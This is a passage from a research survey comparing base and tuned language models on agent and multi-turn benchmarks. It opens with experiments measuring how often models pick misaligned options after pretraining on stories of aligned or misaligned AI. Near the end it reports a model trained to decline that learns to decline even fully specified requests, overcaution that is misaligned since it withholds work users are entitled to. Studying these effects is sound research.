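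| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that stories of aligned AI help is much stronger than the evidence that stories of misaligned AI harm. A model that ignored the content of the options would score about 50%, since each question appeared in both orders. The baseline's 45% and the 51% are both close to that. The stories of misaligned AI also made no difference on the textbook questions, but the stories of aligned AI had a large effect even on questions the documents didn't cover.

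The difference persisted after all four models went through the same instruction tuning and DPO. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the baseline chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, while the model trained on stories of aligned AI chose it 9% of the time. The model trained on stories of misaligned AI also did better than the baseline, perhaps because early exposure to bad behavior makes that behavior easier to target in post-training.

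It made only a small difference whether the model saw stories of aligned AI throughout pretraining or only at the end. In one comparison, a model that had seen them throughout made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time after post-training. The rate was 15.2% for a model that saw them only in an extra billion tokens at the end, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. The added stories lowered average scores across seven ability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

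These results come from single questions with two options, so they show what a model predicts an AI would choose, not what the model would do over a long task with real tools. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once. Their post-training safety data dealt mostly with misuse by people, and post-training aimed at deception or power-seeking by AI might have narrowed the gap.

### Comparing base models from 2022 and 2026

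An early Codex model and Qwen3.5 therefore differ in the kind of training they received as well as the amount. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) calls OpenAI's davinci-002 a relatively "clean" example of a model before alignment. It notes that outsiders cannot rule out that newer base models, such as Llama and Mistral, were trained on other models' output. Developers may include such output deliberately, and it also enters training data through the web, where chatbot text has become common since late 2022.

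Older base models had seen some dialogue too, such as the GitHub issues in StarCoder's training data. But people wrote those issues to each other, while a 2026 pretraining mix may contain the kind of logs developers use to tune agents.

A 2026 base model that fixes a third of real bugs is good evidence that an agent can work without post-training, but it gives little evidence that predicting ordinary text is enough, or that a 2022 model could have done the same with a better prompt. Qin and colleagues' stage 1 checkpoint is the most useful model described here for judging whether ordinary text is enough, because it had not yet been trained on the instruction or agent data. It usually got the format right but seldom fixed the bug.

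Moving instruction data into pretraining also lowers estimates of what post-training adds, because the base model starts out better, even if the finished assistant is the same. Repeating Lin and colleagues' count of matching tokens on Olmo 3 would partly measure how much tuning data its developers had already put into pretraining.

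## Success on multi-turn tasks before and after tuning

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a benchmark called MINT to test seven pairs of open models, each a base model and its tuned version, on the same multi-turn tasks. In five of the pairs, the tuned version solved fewer tasks.

Newer models have long outperformed all of these, and developers now tune their models differently. The experiment is still worth examining because the published results are detailed enough to show where the losses came from.

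### How MINT works

MINT contains 586 tasks from eight existing datasets: 316 reasoning problems, 136 Python exercises and 134 household chores in the text game ALFWorld. To choose them, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on 29,307 tasks, dropped those it finished within two turns, and took a sample of the rest.

In each turn, the model can write out its reasoning. It then either runs Python code, placed between "execute" tags, or proposes an answer between "solution" tags. The code can call ready-made functions. In reasoning tasks, one function searches Wikipedia, and in the household game, functions let the model go to a place, open a cupboard or pick something up. The program returns the output or error message and the number of turns left.

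The model gets up to five turns and can propose up to two answers. If an answer is wrong, the simulated user says only that it is wrong. Most chores take more than five actions, but the model can take several in one turn by writing code that calls several functions.

In a second version of the test, GPT-4 plays a more helpful user and comments on each turn without seeing the correct solution. Human judges found its comments at least as helpful as human-written ones 91.2% of the time.

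Base and tuned models got the same standardised prompts, with worked examples that gave the base models a pattern to continue. The same prompt may still suit one version better than the other.

### Success within five turns

Code Llama is Llama 2 with additional pretraining on code. Xu, Su and colleagues (*Lemur*, 2023) made the 70-billion-parameter model Lemur by training Llama 2 further on code and then tuning it. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved within five turns.

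| Model | Tuning | Base | Tuned | Base, GPT-4 feedback | Tuned, GPT-4 feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | Instruction tuning | 4.3 | 8.7 | 16.2 | 25.9 |
| Code Llama 13B | Instruction tuning | 18.4 | 14.5 | 31.9 | 22.4 |
| Code Llama 34B | Instruction tuning | 28.2 | 17.1 | 42.7 | 27.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | RLHF | 9.7 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 9.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | RLHF | 14.5 | 11.9 | 23.2 | 17.6 |
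| Llama 2 70B | RLHF | 26.4 | 17.9 | 35.3 | 26.6 |
| Lemur 70B | Instruction tuning | 26.3 | 37.0 | 33.8 | 43.7 |

Feedback helped every model in the table, but it didn't change which version in each pair scored higher. Llama 2 70B gained 8.9 points from feedback before RLHF and 8.7 after, so an inability to use feedback doesn't explain the chat version's lower score.

Wang and colleagues also ran the tests with lower turn limits. With one turn, the tuned version was level or ahead in all seven pairs, although every model in the table solved less than 5% of the tasks. With two turns, the untuned Llama 2 70B led its chat version by 19.4% to 14.3%, reversing their single-turn order. Raising the limit from two turns to five added 7.0 points to the untuned model's score and 3.6 to the chat version's.

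Some of the smaller differences could be noise. Each turn limit was a separate run, and the untuned Code Llama 7B solved 7.2% of tasks with a limit of four turns but only 4.3% with five, so its apparent gain from tuning is 2.5 points at four turns and 4.4 at five. With 586 tasks, chance could also explain the drops of two or three points for the smaller Llama 2 models. The drops for the largest Code Llama and Llama 2 models are too big to be chance.

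### Reasoning problems and household chores

The averages combine increases and decreases. Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of tasks solved without feedback, before and after tuning.

| Model | Reasoning | Household game | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 0.0 → 7.9 | 18.7 → 17.2 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
| Code Llama 13B | 8.5 → 4.8 | 56.0 → 50.0 | 4.4 → 2.2 |
| Code Llama 34B | 17.4 → 14.9 | 63.4 → 37.3 | 18.4 → 2.2 |
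| Llama 2 7B | 2.9 → 13.6 | 35.8 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.5 → 19.6 | 50.0 → 3.7 | 5.2 → 2.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 18.7 → 20.2 | 59.0 → 21.6 | 12.5 → 8.8 |
| Lemur 70B | 16.1 → 31.6 | 61.2 → 59.7 | 15.4 → 27.2 |

Llama 2 70B got slightly better at reasoning after RLHF but lost most of its ability to do chores in a household game. It solved five more reasoning problems and five fewer programming exercises, and completed 50 fewer chores, so the chores account for its entire net loss.

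The split is even wider for the smaller Llama 2 models. The 13-billion-parameter chat version solved 62 reasoning problems, compared with 11 for the base model, but only 5 chores, compared with 67. Without the household game in MINT, the 70-billion-parameter model would have solved 76 tasks both before and after RLHF. RLHF would have appeared to help the two smaller models a lot, raising their totals from 9 to 43 and from 18 to 65.

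All seven models did worse at chores after tuning, though Lemur lost only two. One possible reason is that the chores follow a fixed pattern. The player finds an object, perhaps washes or heats it, and puts it somewhere, much as in a worked example. Pretraining teaches a model to continue patterns, and Verma and colleagues found that success in this game depends heavily on having an example of the same kind of chore. Tuning teaches a model to answer in a style of its own, which could make it follow the examples less closely. This is a guess that could be tested by running both versions with different examples or with none.

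MINT states in its abstract that instruction tuning and RLHF "generally hurt" multi-turn ability, but its discussion section says it is hard to conclude that RLHF in general makes models worse. This caution is justified because all three RLHF models came from one developer and one training recipe. Meta had also instruction-tuned them before RLHF, so comparing them with the base model can't separate the effects of the two stages. MINT's tasks also include all the information the model needs, so they wouldn't reveal other possible effects of preference training, such as asking fewer clarifying questions.

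In a smaller experiment with the roles reversed, several models gave feedback to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its success rate fell by 0.5 points with feedback from the untuned Llama 2 70B and by 14.0 points with feedback from the chat version. Feedback from Code Llama 34B raised it by 2.4 points when that model was untuned and by 3.2 points after tuning. Skill at the tasks doesn't explain the pattern, because feedback from a longer-context version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that was better at the tasks also lowered the success rate.

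### Wrong tags and stray backslashes

Code Llama 34B solved 165 tasks before instruction tuning and 100 after. The 65 lost tasks were 35 chores, 22 programming exercises and 8 reasoning problems.

The tuned model wrapped its code in a [PYTHON] tag at least once in each of the 136 programming exercises, although the prompt asked for "execute" or "solution" tags and the examples showed them. Meta had used the [PYTHON] tag when it generated programming exercises for the model's tuning data, because it made the code easy to extract. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to it. The 13-billion-parameter version used the tag in only about 2% of exercises and the 7-billion-parameter version never did, perhaps because larger models memorise more of their tuning data.

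In one sample run, the model sent code in the wrong tag, and the program replied that it didn't recognise the input and showed the correct tags. The model sent the same code in the wrong tag again. It apologised and used the right tag on its third turn, having used two of its five turns without running anything.

Even if the tag caused every lost programming exercise, it could explain only about a third of the model's total loss:

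(18.4 − 2.2) × 136 / 586 ≈ 3.8 of the 11.1 points

The model could write code. In Xu and colleagues' single-turn tests, it solved 41.5% of the problems in HumanEval and 57.0% of those in MBPP, another set of short Python exercises. MINT took its programming tasks from both datasets. Xu and colleagues also tested the model on multi-turn command-line tasks, where it scored 36.0%, slightly better than the tuned Lemur.

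Wrong tags don't explain the 35 lost chores, because the tuned model almost never used one in the household game. It averaged 0.04 unparsable turns out of 3.83 per chore. Llama 2 13B Chat produced essentially no unparsable turns in the game and still completed only 3.7% of the chores. These counts cover only the tags, not errors in the code between them, such as calling a function that doesn't exist or passing a function the wrong object.

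Instruction tuning made the smallest Code Llama better at following the required format. The program couldn't parse 58% of the base model's turns overall, or 79% of its turns on reasoning problems. After tuning, the overall share fell to 7%. All of the improvement in task success came from reasoning and programming, where the base model had scored zero. The tuned model completed two fewer chores than the base model.

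Bad tuning data did even more damage to the two Vicuna models, which were made by tuning Llama 2 on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. About 15% of those conversations contain a stray backslash before an underscore. Vicuna 13B reproduced this error in 90% of the programming exercises and 87% of the chores. The backslash causes a syntax error in Python, and several of the game's functions, such as `take_from`, have an underscore in their names. Vicuna 13B completed 8.2% of the chores, while the 7-billion-parameter version, which almost never made the mistake there, completed 29.1%.

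GPT-4's comments didn't always help. In one run, it told Vicuna 13B several times to remove the backslashes from its code. Vicuna apologised and agreed that it should remove them, but its next three pieces of code still contained them.

These failures would have hurt users, but they come from faults in particular datasets that a developer could fix with a search-and-replace, so they are weak evidence about instruction tuning as a method.

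### Lemur's improvement

Lemur is the clearest case in MINT of tuning that helped. Xu and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 70B on 90 billion tokens, with about ten times as much code as ordinary text. They favored languages such as Python, SQL and Bash because their code can be run immediately to return a result. They then tuned the model on about 300,000 examples.

Lemur's extra code pretraining made almost no difference to MINT scores by itself. Before tuning, Lemur solved 26.3% of the tasks and Llama 2 70B solved 26.4%. After tuning, Lemur rose to 37.0% and Llama 2 fell to 17.9%. Code pretraining could still have helped Lemur benefit more from its tuning, but nobody tuned Llama 2 on the same examples to check.

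Wang and colleagues suggest that Lemur improved because its tuning data included multi-turn conversations from ShareGPT. These averaged six rounds each, compared with one or two in the other datasets, but made up only about a fifth of the examples. The rest included 200,000 answers from GPT-4, many with step-by-step reasoning, and about 52,000 coding tasks with solutions. Those examples could also explain the improvement, because Lemur's gains on MINT were in reasoning (from 51 problems to 100) and programming (from 21 exercises to 37). Researchers would need to test a version of Lemur tuned without ShareGPT to separate the two explanations.

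Single-turn benchmark results also make an explanation specific to conversation less likely. Across eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, math and code, Lemur's average rose from 47.9 to 55.0 after tuning, while Llama 2 70B's fell from 43.6 to 40.2. On school math, Lemur's score rose from 54.9% to 66.3%, while Llama 2's fell from 56.8% to 48.7%. Chat tuning seems to have reduced Llama 2's general ability, which would lower its scores on tasks of any length.

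In the household game, the untuned Llama 2 70B completed 59.0% of the chores with no extra code training. Among tuned models, Lemur completed 59.7% of the same chores, Code Llama 34B 37.3% and Llama 2 70B 21.6%. Xu and colleagues compared only the tuned models and concluded that strong coding ability helps a model act in complicated settings. Given the untuned model's result, Lemur's advantage over the other tuned models seems to come more from keeping a skill than from gaining one through code training.

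### Which tuning data helps an agent

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested 29 models in eight settings, including a command line, a database, a card game, an online shop and the same household game. It used only the chat or instruction-tuned versions of the Llama models, so its results can't show what tuning adds to a base model, though they do allow comparisons between kinds of tuning.

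The best-known comparison is between Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 13B Chat, which have the same base model. Vicuna scored higher overall, 0.93 to 0.77. Liu and colleagues took this as evidence that high-quality alignment data matters, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assistant's side of Vicuna's training conversations.

That conclusion depends heavily on one game, in which the model has to solve a riddle by asking yes-or-no questions. To calculate the overall score, Liu and colleagues divided each model's result in a setting by the average across models, then averaged over the eight settings. The average for the riddles was so low (3.5) that Vicuna's score of 8.0 became 2.29 after scaling, while Llama 2 Chat scored zero. Without the riddles, Llama 2 Chat would have come out ahead, at about 0.88 to 0.74. It did much better than Vicuna in the card game (26.4 to 0.1) but was well behind in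 the online shop (25.3 to 41.7).

The order was also different in MINT, where Llama 2 13B Chat solved 11.9% of the tasks and Vicuna 13B, which produced stray backslashes, solved 8.4%. Together, the two benchmarks show that tuning data can help a model in one setting and hurt it in another, but not that either kind of tuning makes a better agent overall.

Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that training on code helps with fixed procedures but can harm more general thinking. The Code Llama models did better in the online shop, where the steps are much the same every time. The 34-billion-parameter version scored 52.1, compared with 5.6 for Llama 2 70B. Code Llama did worse in the card game and, more surprisingly, its largest version scored only 2.8 at the Linux command line, compared with 9.7 for Llama 2 70B. However, Code Llama and Llama 2 Chat also had different alignment training, which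 could have caused some of these differences.

Format errors were common in AgentBench too, ending 53.3% of database tasks across all the models. Even GPT-4 sometimes made them. When asked to change a value in a table, it explained the syntax of SQL's UPDATE statement and said it would execute the operation, but didn't write the command. Liu and colleagues speculate that models absorb certain output patterns in training and fall back on them instead of following the instructions.

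### Untuned GPT-3 on web pages

*Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) seems to contradict MINT. In this study, models operate small web pages by typing and clicking. The model first writes a plan. It is then prompted to find problems with the plan, and prompted again to write a better one. For each step, it proposes an action and revises it to fit the page's HTML. If the program can't execute the result, the model can try to correct it up to three times before the task counts as a failure.

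Kim and colleagues compared GPT-3 with two tuned models, InstructGPT and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on nine of these tasks, which ranged from clicking a shape to guessing a number. They concluded that models "struggle to effectively complete tasks without instruction fine-tuning".

They also observed that GPT-3 could understand HTML and reason about it well enough, so it may have failed because nobody had engineered a prompt to suit it rather than because it lacked the ability. The method relies on the model carrying out requests such as finding problems with a plan, which instruction tuning teaches. A base model might just as well continue the plan or write another request.

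GPT-3 was also at a disadvantage because its context window held only 2,049 tokens, half as many as the tuned models' windows, and the examples, the plan and the page's HTML all had to fit in it. OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of the tuned models, so they may have differed from GPT-3 in size as well as tuning. Kim and colleagues sorted the nine tasks into easy, medium and hard by how often GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded, so the labels reflect difficulty for a tuned model.

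### How the prompt could reconcile the results

The findings of MINT and the web-page study can both be right. MINT gave base models worked examples of the whole task to continue. The web-page study also included a few demonstrations, but its method depended on the model obeying a series of instructions. A base model should do relatively well at continuing examples and badly at following a series of instructions. A tuned model has trouble continuing examples if the prompt calls for a format that conflicts with its training.

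MINT and AgentBench both used the household game, so comparing their results shows how much the surrounding program can matter. In AgentBench, the model writes one action at a time in plain text after the label "ACTION", while in MINT it calls Python functions. The table gives the percentage of chores that the same tuned models completed in each benchmark.

| Model | MINT | AgentBench |
|---|---|---|
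| GPT-4 | 84.3 | 78.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.8 | 16.0 |
| Code Llama 13B Instruct | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Code Llama 34B Instruct | 37.3 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 21.6 | 2.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 8.2 | 8.0 |

Code Llama 13B Instruct completed half of the chores in MINT, where actions are written in Python, and none in AgentBench, where they are written in plain text. Tuning lowered its MINT score by only six points. The format may not explain the whole gap, because the benchmarks also differ in other ways, such as the number of turns and the choice of chores. But a researcher who had only the AgentBench result would conclude that the model couldn't do the chores at all. GPT-4's score barely changed between the two benchmarks, which is a sign of reliability.

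Other results support this. Xu and colleagues found that models did better on a web browsing benchmark when they wrote their actions as Python functions than when they used the benchmark's own command language. In the ASAP tests, changing only the log format affected the untuned Qwen3.5-35B much more than tuning affected any model in MINT.

A fairer experiment, which none of these studies ran, would test each version twice, once with the prompt that works best for the base model and once with the prompt that works best for the tuned one. If the tuned version still lost with its best prompt, that would mean tuning had reduced its ability, while a win would mean the prompt had caused the earlier loss.

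### Base and post-trained agents in 2026

The results are very different for recent models. Qin and colleagues compared the base and released versions of two of the models they had tested with ASAP, again using the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The first four columns of figures are percentages of runs, except that repairs after a failed test are given as a percentage of the opportunities to make one.

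| Measure | Qwen3.5-35B, base | Qwen3.5-35B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed the bug | 34.23 | 49.40 | 37.70 | 74.00 |
| Made a valid edit to the source code | 69.99 | 79.41 | 62.12 | 96.34 |
| Tested its work | 85.90 | 96.80 | 76.80 | 99.77 |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.80 | 63.78 | 28.28 | 57.27 |
| Submitted its work | 20.57 | 52.17 | 26.81 | 89.02 |
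| Produced no patch | 22.63 | 13.04 | 34.67 | 1.60 |

After post-training, MiMo's success rate almost doubled, from 37.70% to 74.00%. The base model often kept searching the code without changing anything, but the post-trained model rarely did. It also made a submission in 89.02% of runs, up from 26.81%. Both models became about twice as likely to try another edit after a test failed, which is the kind of recovery that matters most in a long task.

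A good part of MiMo's improvement came from producing patches more often. The base model's patches were correct about 58% of the time, so producing a patch in 98.4% of runs at that accuracy would have raised its success rate to about 57%. That increase is a little over half of the total gain. The rest would have to come from better patches, since about 75% of the post-trained model's patches were correct. By the same calculation, extra attempts account for only about a quarter of Qwen3.5-35B's gain. These are rough estimates, because the bugs the base models never tried to fix were probably harder than average.

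Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because they ran the base models in ASAP, with its borrowed opening steps and hints, but ran the post-trained models in the original SWE-agent scaffold.

This difference could make the gap look smaller or larger than it is. The base models did much worse without the borrowed opening, so the gap might have been wider if they hadn't had it. But SWE-agent's designers built it for models that can follow instructions, and the post-trained models might have done worse in ASAP. ASAP also stops a run after 30 steps, which may have cut off some base models before they could submit.

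Even so, the scaffold alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 36 points in real repairs. The gain is also the opposite of what happened to most of the models in MINT. A likely reason is that developers now train models to work as agents, often with reinforcement learning on whole tasks, whereas the tuning data in 2023 was mostly conversations and single answers.

### The same tuning for four models

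Released models differ in their post-training as well as in their base models, so Qin and colleagues gave four base models the same light instruction tuning on 70,000 examples. They then tested the tuned models in SWE-agent, three times on each of the 500 bugs. The table shows the average percentage of bugs fixed per run.

| Model | Base, in ASAP | After 70,000 examples, in SWE-agent | Difference |
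|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.12 | 18.70 | +11.58 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38 | 19.60 | +12.22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85 | 24.60 | +2.75 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23 | 37.47 | +3.24 |

The two weakest models more than doubled their success rates, while the two strongest gained about three points each. The ranking stayed the same, but the gap between the best and worst shrank from 27 points to 19. One explanation is that the stronger models had already learned in pretraining much of what light tuning could teach them about the tasks.

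This is less certain because the base and tuned models used different scaffolds, and only the base models had the borrowed opening. Without it, Qwen3.5-35B would probably have fixed only about 25% of the bugs before tuning. Its gain from tuning would then be about 12 points, as large as the weak models' gains. Qin and colleagues didn't test the weak base models without the opening, so it isn't clear whether those models benefited more from tuning or only lost less from the change of scaffold.

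Qwen3.5-35B fixed 37.47% of the bugs after tuning on 70,000 examples and 49.40% after its developers' full post-training, using the same scaffold.

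## How preference training changes conversation

A bug report usually gives an agent most of what it needs, but people in conversation often leave things out. The best reply may then be a question, which preference training can discourage because it usually relies on judgments of single replies. Suppose someone asks for a birthday cake recipe, and one reply gives a recipe with walnuts while the other asks about allergies. A judge who sees only these two replies may well prefer the recipe, since it does what the person asked. The benefit of asking would appear only a turn later, when the person mentions a nut allergy.

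### Asking and acknowledging

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, looked for this effect in three things people do to make sure they understand each other: asking clarifying questions about what someone meant, asking follow-up questions to learn more, and acknowledging what they have heard ("I see"). They took 100 human conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and requests for charity donations. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, a model read the conversation up to that point and wrote its own version. GPT-4 then labelled the messages.

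On average, GPT-3.5 did these things 77.5% less often than the people did. In one conversation, someone was sad that their work friends were upset with them for leaving for a new job. The human supporter asked whether they were happy about the new position, while GPT-3.5 offered sympathy and reassurance.

To look for the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B themselves, first with instruction tuning and then with DPO, and tested ten checkpoints from each stage on the emotional-support conversations. They measured how well the model's choices matched the human supporter's with Cohen's kappa:

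κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of turns on which the model and the person made the same choice, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Two people doing the same task scored 0.30 to 0.48, depending on the act.

Instruction tuning had no measurable effect on agreement. Agreement fell as DPO training went on, and its correlation with the number of training steps was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements.

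The frequencies changed less neatly. The table gives the percentage of messages containing each act, followed by the model's agreement with the human supporter.

| Act | People | Instruction-tuned | After DPO | Agreement, instruction-tuned | Agreement, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.87 | 20.03 | 15.99 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.89 | 12.08 | 19.11 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
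| Clarifying question | 3.05 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

After DPO, the model asked fewer questions overall, as expected from the mechanism, but it asked slightly more clarifying questions and acknowledged people more often than the human supporters did. Its timing got worse for all of these. The differences in agreement between the two columns are within the margin of error, so the main evidence is the steady decline across checkpoints, all from one training run. DPO also started from the instruction-tuned checkpoint with the best agreement, so some decline was likely by chance.

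Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human feedback also support the result. Agreement was 42.5% lower after DPO and 39.0% lower after PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

The training data is a plausible cause. In UltraFeedback, the preference dataset used for Mistral, 13.77% of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.35% of rejected ones. This count is crude because it includes every question, even a closing "Would you like to know more?" Questions were also rare in the instruction-tuning data, where the assistant asked one in only 11.83% of conversations, so the model had little chance to learn to ask them at that stage.

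Prompting increased how often the model asked questions more easily than it improved their timing. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask questions where necessary and show empathy, its rate of follow-up questions rose from 10.76% to 42.32%, far above the human rate. Its agreement with humans on when to ask them rose from 0.12 to 0.26. For clarifying questions, agreement was slightly worse than chance.

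Shaikh and colleagues didn't include the untuned Mistral in this comparison. Their results suggest that preference training makes an instruction-tuned model worse at choosing when to ask, but not that a base model would choose better.

### Lost in conversation

Answering too soon is most harmful when a request arrives in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one per turn. *SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study and gives an example of a math problem divided this way. The user first asks what percentage of students are in hip-hop dance. The next messages add that the class has 20 students, 20% chose contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students chose jazz, and the rest are in hip-hop.

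The correct answer is 60%, because four of the twenty students chose contemporary and four of the other sixteen chose jazz, which leaves twelve in hip-hop. But a model that answers after the third message might count everyone outside contemporary as hip-hop and give 80%. That wrong answer then remains in the model's input at every later turn.

Laban and colleagues ran each task several times and separated ability from consistency. For scores S₁, …, Sₙ from n runs of one task, they calculated

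average performance = (S₁ + … + Sₙ) / n

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Setti and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They found that average performance was 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces than when they came all at once. Aptitude fell by only 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could usually still do the task on a good run, but they had far more bad runs.

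For tasks that a model either passes or fails, these measures make the contrast look sharper than it is. With ten runs, a model that succeeds eight times and a model that succeeds twice both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A drop from ten successes to eight raises unreliability from 0 to 100 without changing aptitude. On such tasks, aptitude is closer to Pass@k than to what a user would normally get.

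Newer models still do worse when instructions come in pieces. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models on the same six kinds of task. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o lost 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. Grok 4.5 scored highest with complete instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost fewer points.

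### The effect of a model's own earlier replies

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' earlier replies caused the problem. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, and replaced all of the model's replies before the final one with "Acknowledged." They then had the model write its final answer again.

The edit raised scores by 2.7 points on average. Scores rose by 22.3 points when the model had to produce function calls but fell by 13.3 points when it had to write code, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is useful even if it is incomplete. On pass-or-fail tasks, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

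Some answers would have changed without any edit to the history, because the models didn't always give the same answer twice, even at the most predictable sampling setting. Li and colleagues checked this on 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B. Editing the history scored 35.8 points higher than only regenerating the final answer, so chance doesn't explain the gain in those conversations.

They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than it did with complete instructions. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score, but most replacements made no difference and about one in ten made the result worse. Deleting all of a model's earlier replies would therefore remove useful work along with the mistakes.

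These experiments show that a model's earlier statements can lead it away from a correct answer. They don't show that tuning makes a model favor its own statements over the user's, because all five models were already tuned. Base models also build on earlier mistakes, as Codex did when its prompt contained buggy code. Researchers could measure the effect of tuning by running the same replay on a base model and its tuned version, using conversations in which the user and the assistant disagree.

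### Unreliable models or misunderstood users?

Laban and colleagues blamed the models' unreliability, pointing out that they make assumptions early and then hold on to them. In February 2026, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argued that the underlying problem is a mismatch between what the user means and what the model takes them to mean. They split the chance of a response R, given the conversation C, into two parts:

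P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

The sum runs over the possible intentions I. The first factor is the model's ability to carry out a request it has understood, and the second is its ability to work out the request from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that only the second fails. When a request is vague, the model assumes what an average user would want. They consider this a sensible response to training that rewards helpfulness and often penalises evasive answers. They conclude that neither scale nor better training can close the gap alone, because a larger model would only get better at predicting the average user.

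Their remedy is a second model, the mediator, which rewrites the whole conversation as one complete request before the assistant receives it. The mediator follows rules that another model wrote by comparing failed conversations with successful single prompts. The table gives average scores on four kinds of task.

| Model | Complete instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
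| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The 91.1 for GPT-5.2 is the mean of its four task scores, although Liu and colleagues report 92.7. The mediator also made results more consistent. For GPT-4o-mini, the average gap between the best and worst of five runs was about 17 points with complete instructions and 46 when the instructions were given in pieces. Adding the mediator reduced the 46-point gap to 31.

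The theory fits an ambiguous request better than it fits this test. By the last turn, the simulated user has stated every requirement. Models do much better when they get the same information in one message, so they must be failing to use it when it is spread over several turns.

The mediator may also help by removing the assistant's wrong guesses, as Li and colleagues did with "Acknowledged.", and not only by interpreting the user better. One of its rules is to collect the details the user gave and ignore the AI's responses. But how the request is rewritten evidently matters, since an ordinary summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 54.7, and a memory system raised it to 56.5.

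Setti and colleagues propose a different cause, which is that nothing in a conversation marks which turns matter. Their method labels each of the user's messages by its estimated relevance before the model answers. It raised average scores for all three models on all three tasks tested, by as much as 37.7%. But in the dance problem, it labelled both the question and the statement that the rest do hip-hop as "uncertain". The model needs the question to know what to calculate, so the gains may not depend on the labels being right.

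### Training models to wait

In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on whole conversations to try to keep models from getting lost when a problem arrives in pieces over several turns. In most conversations, they gave the model every piece and rewarded it for a correct final answer. In a tenth of them, they withheld some pieces and rewarded the model for declining to answer. Training started with problems split into two pieces and moved up to five as the model improved.

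Qwen3-8B's score with instructions given in pieces rose from 62.6% to 75.1% of its score with the same pieces in one prompt, averaged over four kinds of task. This ratio could also rise if the single-prompt score fell, but most of the gain came from a higher average score with instructions in pieces, which went from about 51 to 61. The model also recognised 73.4% of unanswerable requests, up from 33.5%.

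When Li and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, only for correct answers, the share of unanswerable requests it declined fell from 23.0% to 17.4%. When they rewarded declining in half of the conversations, that share rose to 92.8%, but the model also learned to decline when it had all the information it needed. Its score on instructions given in pieces fell to 27.4% of its single-prompt score.

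In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) had models learn from their own single-turn answers. They first tuned each model on conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for missing details until the request is complete. They then gave two copies of the model the same problem, one in a single prompt and the other in pieces over a conversation that included its own earlier replies. Training moved the second copy's probabilities for each token of the final answer towards the first copy's. Context distillation, which Askell and colleagues used to train a model to behave as if it had been given a long prompt, works on the same principle.

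The table gives accuracy on school math problems. The middle column is before this training and the last is after it.

| Model | All pieces in one prompt | In conversation, before | In conversation, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4-14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 |

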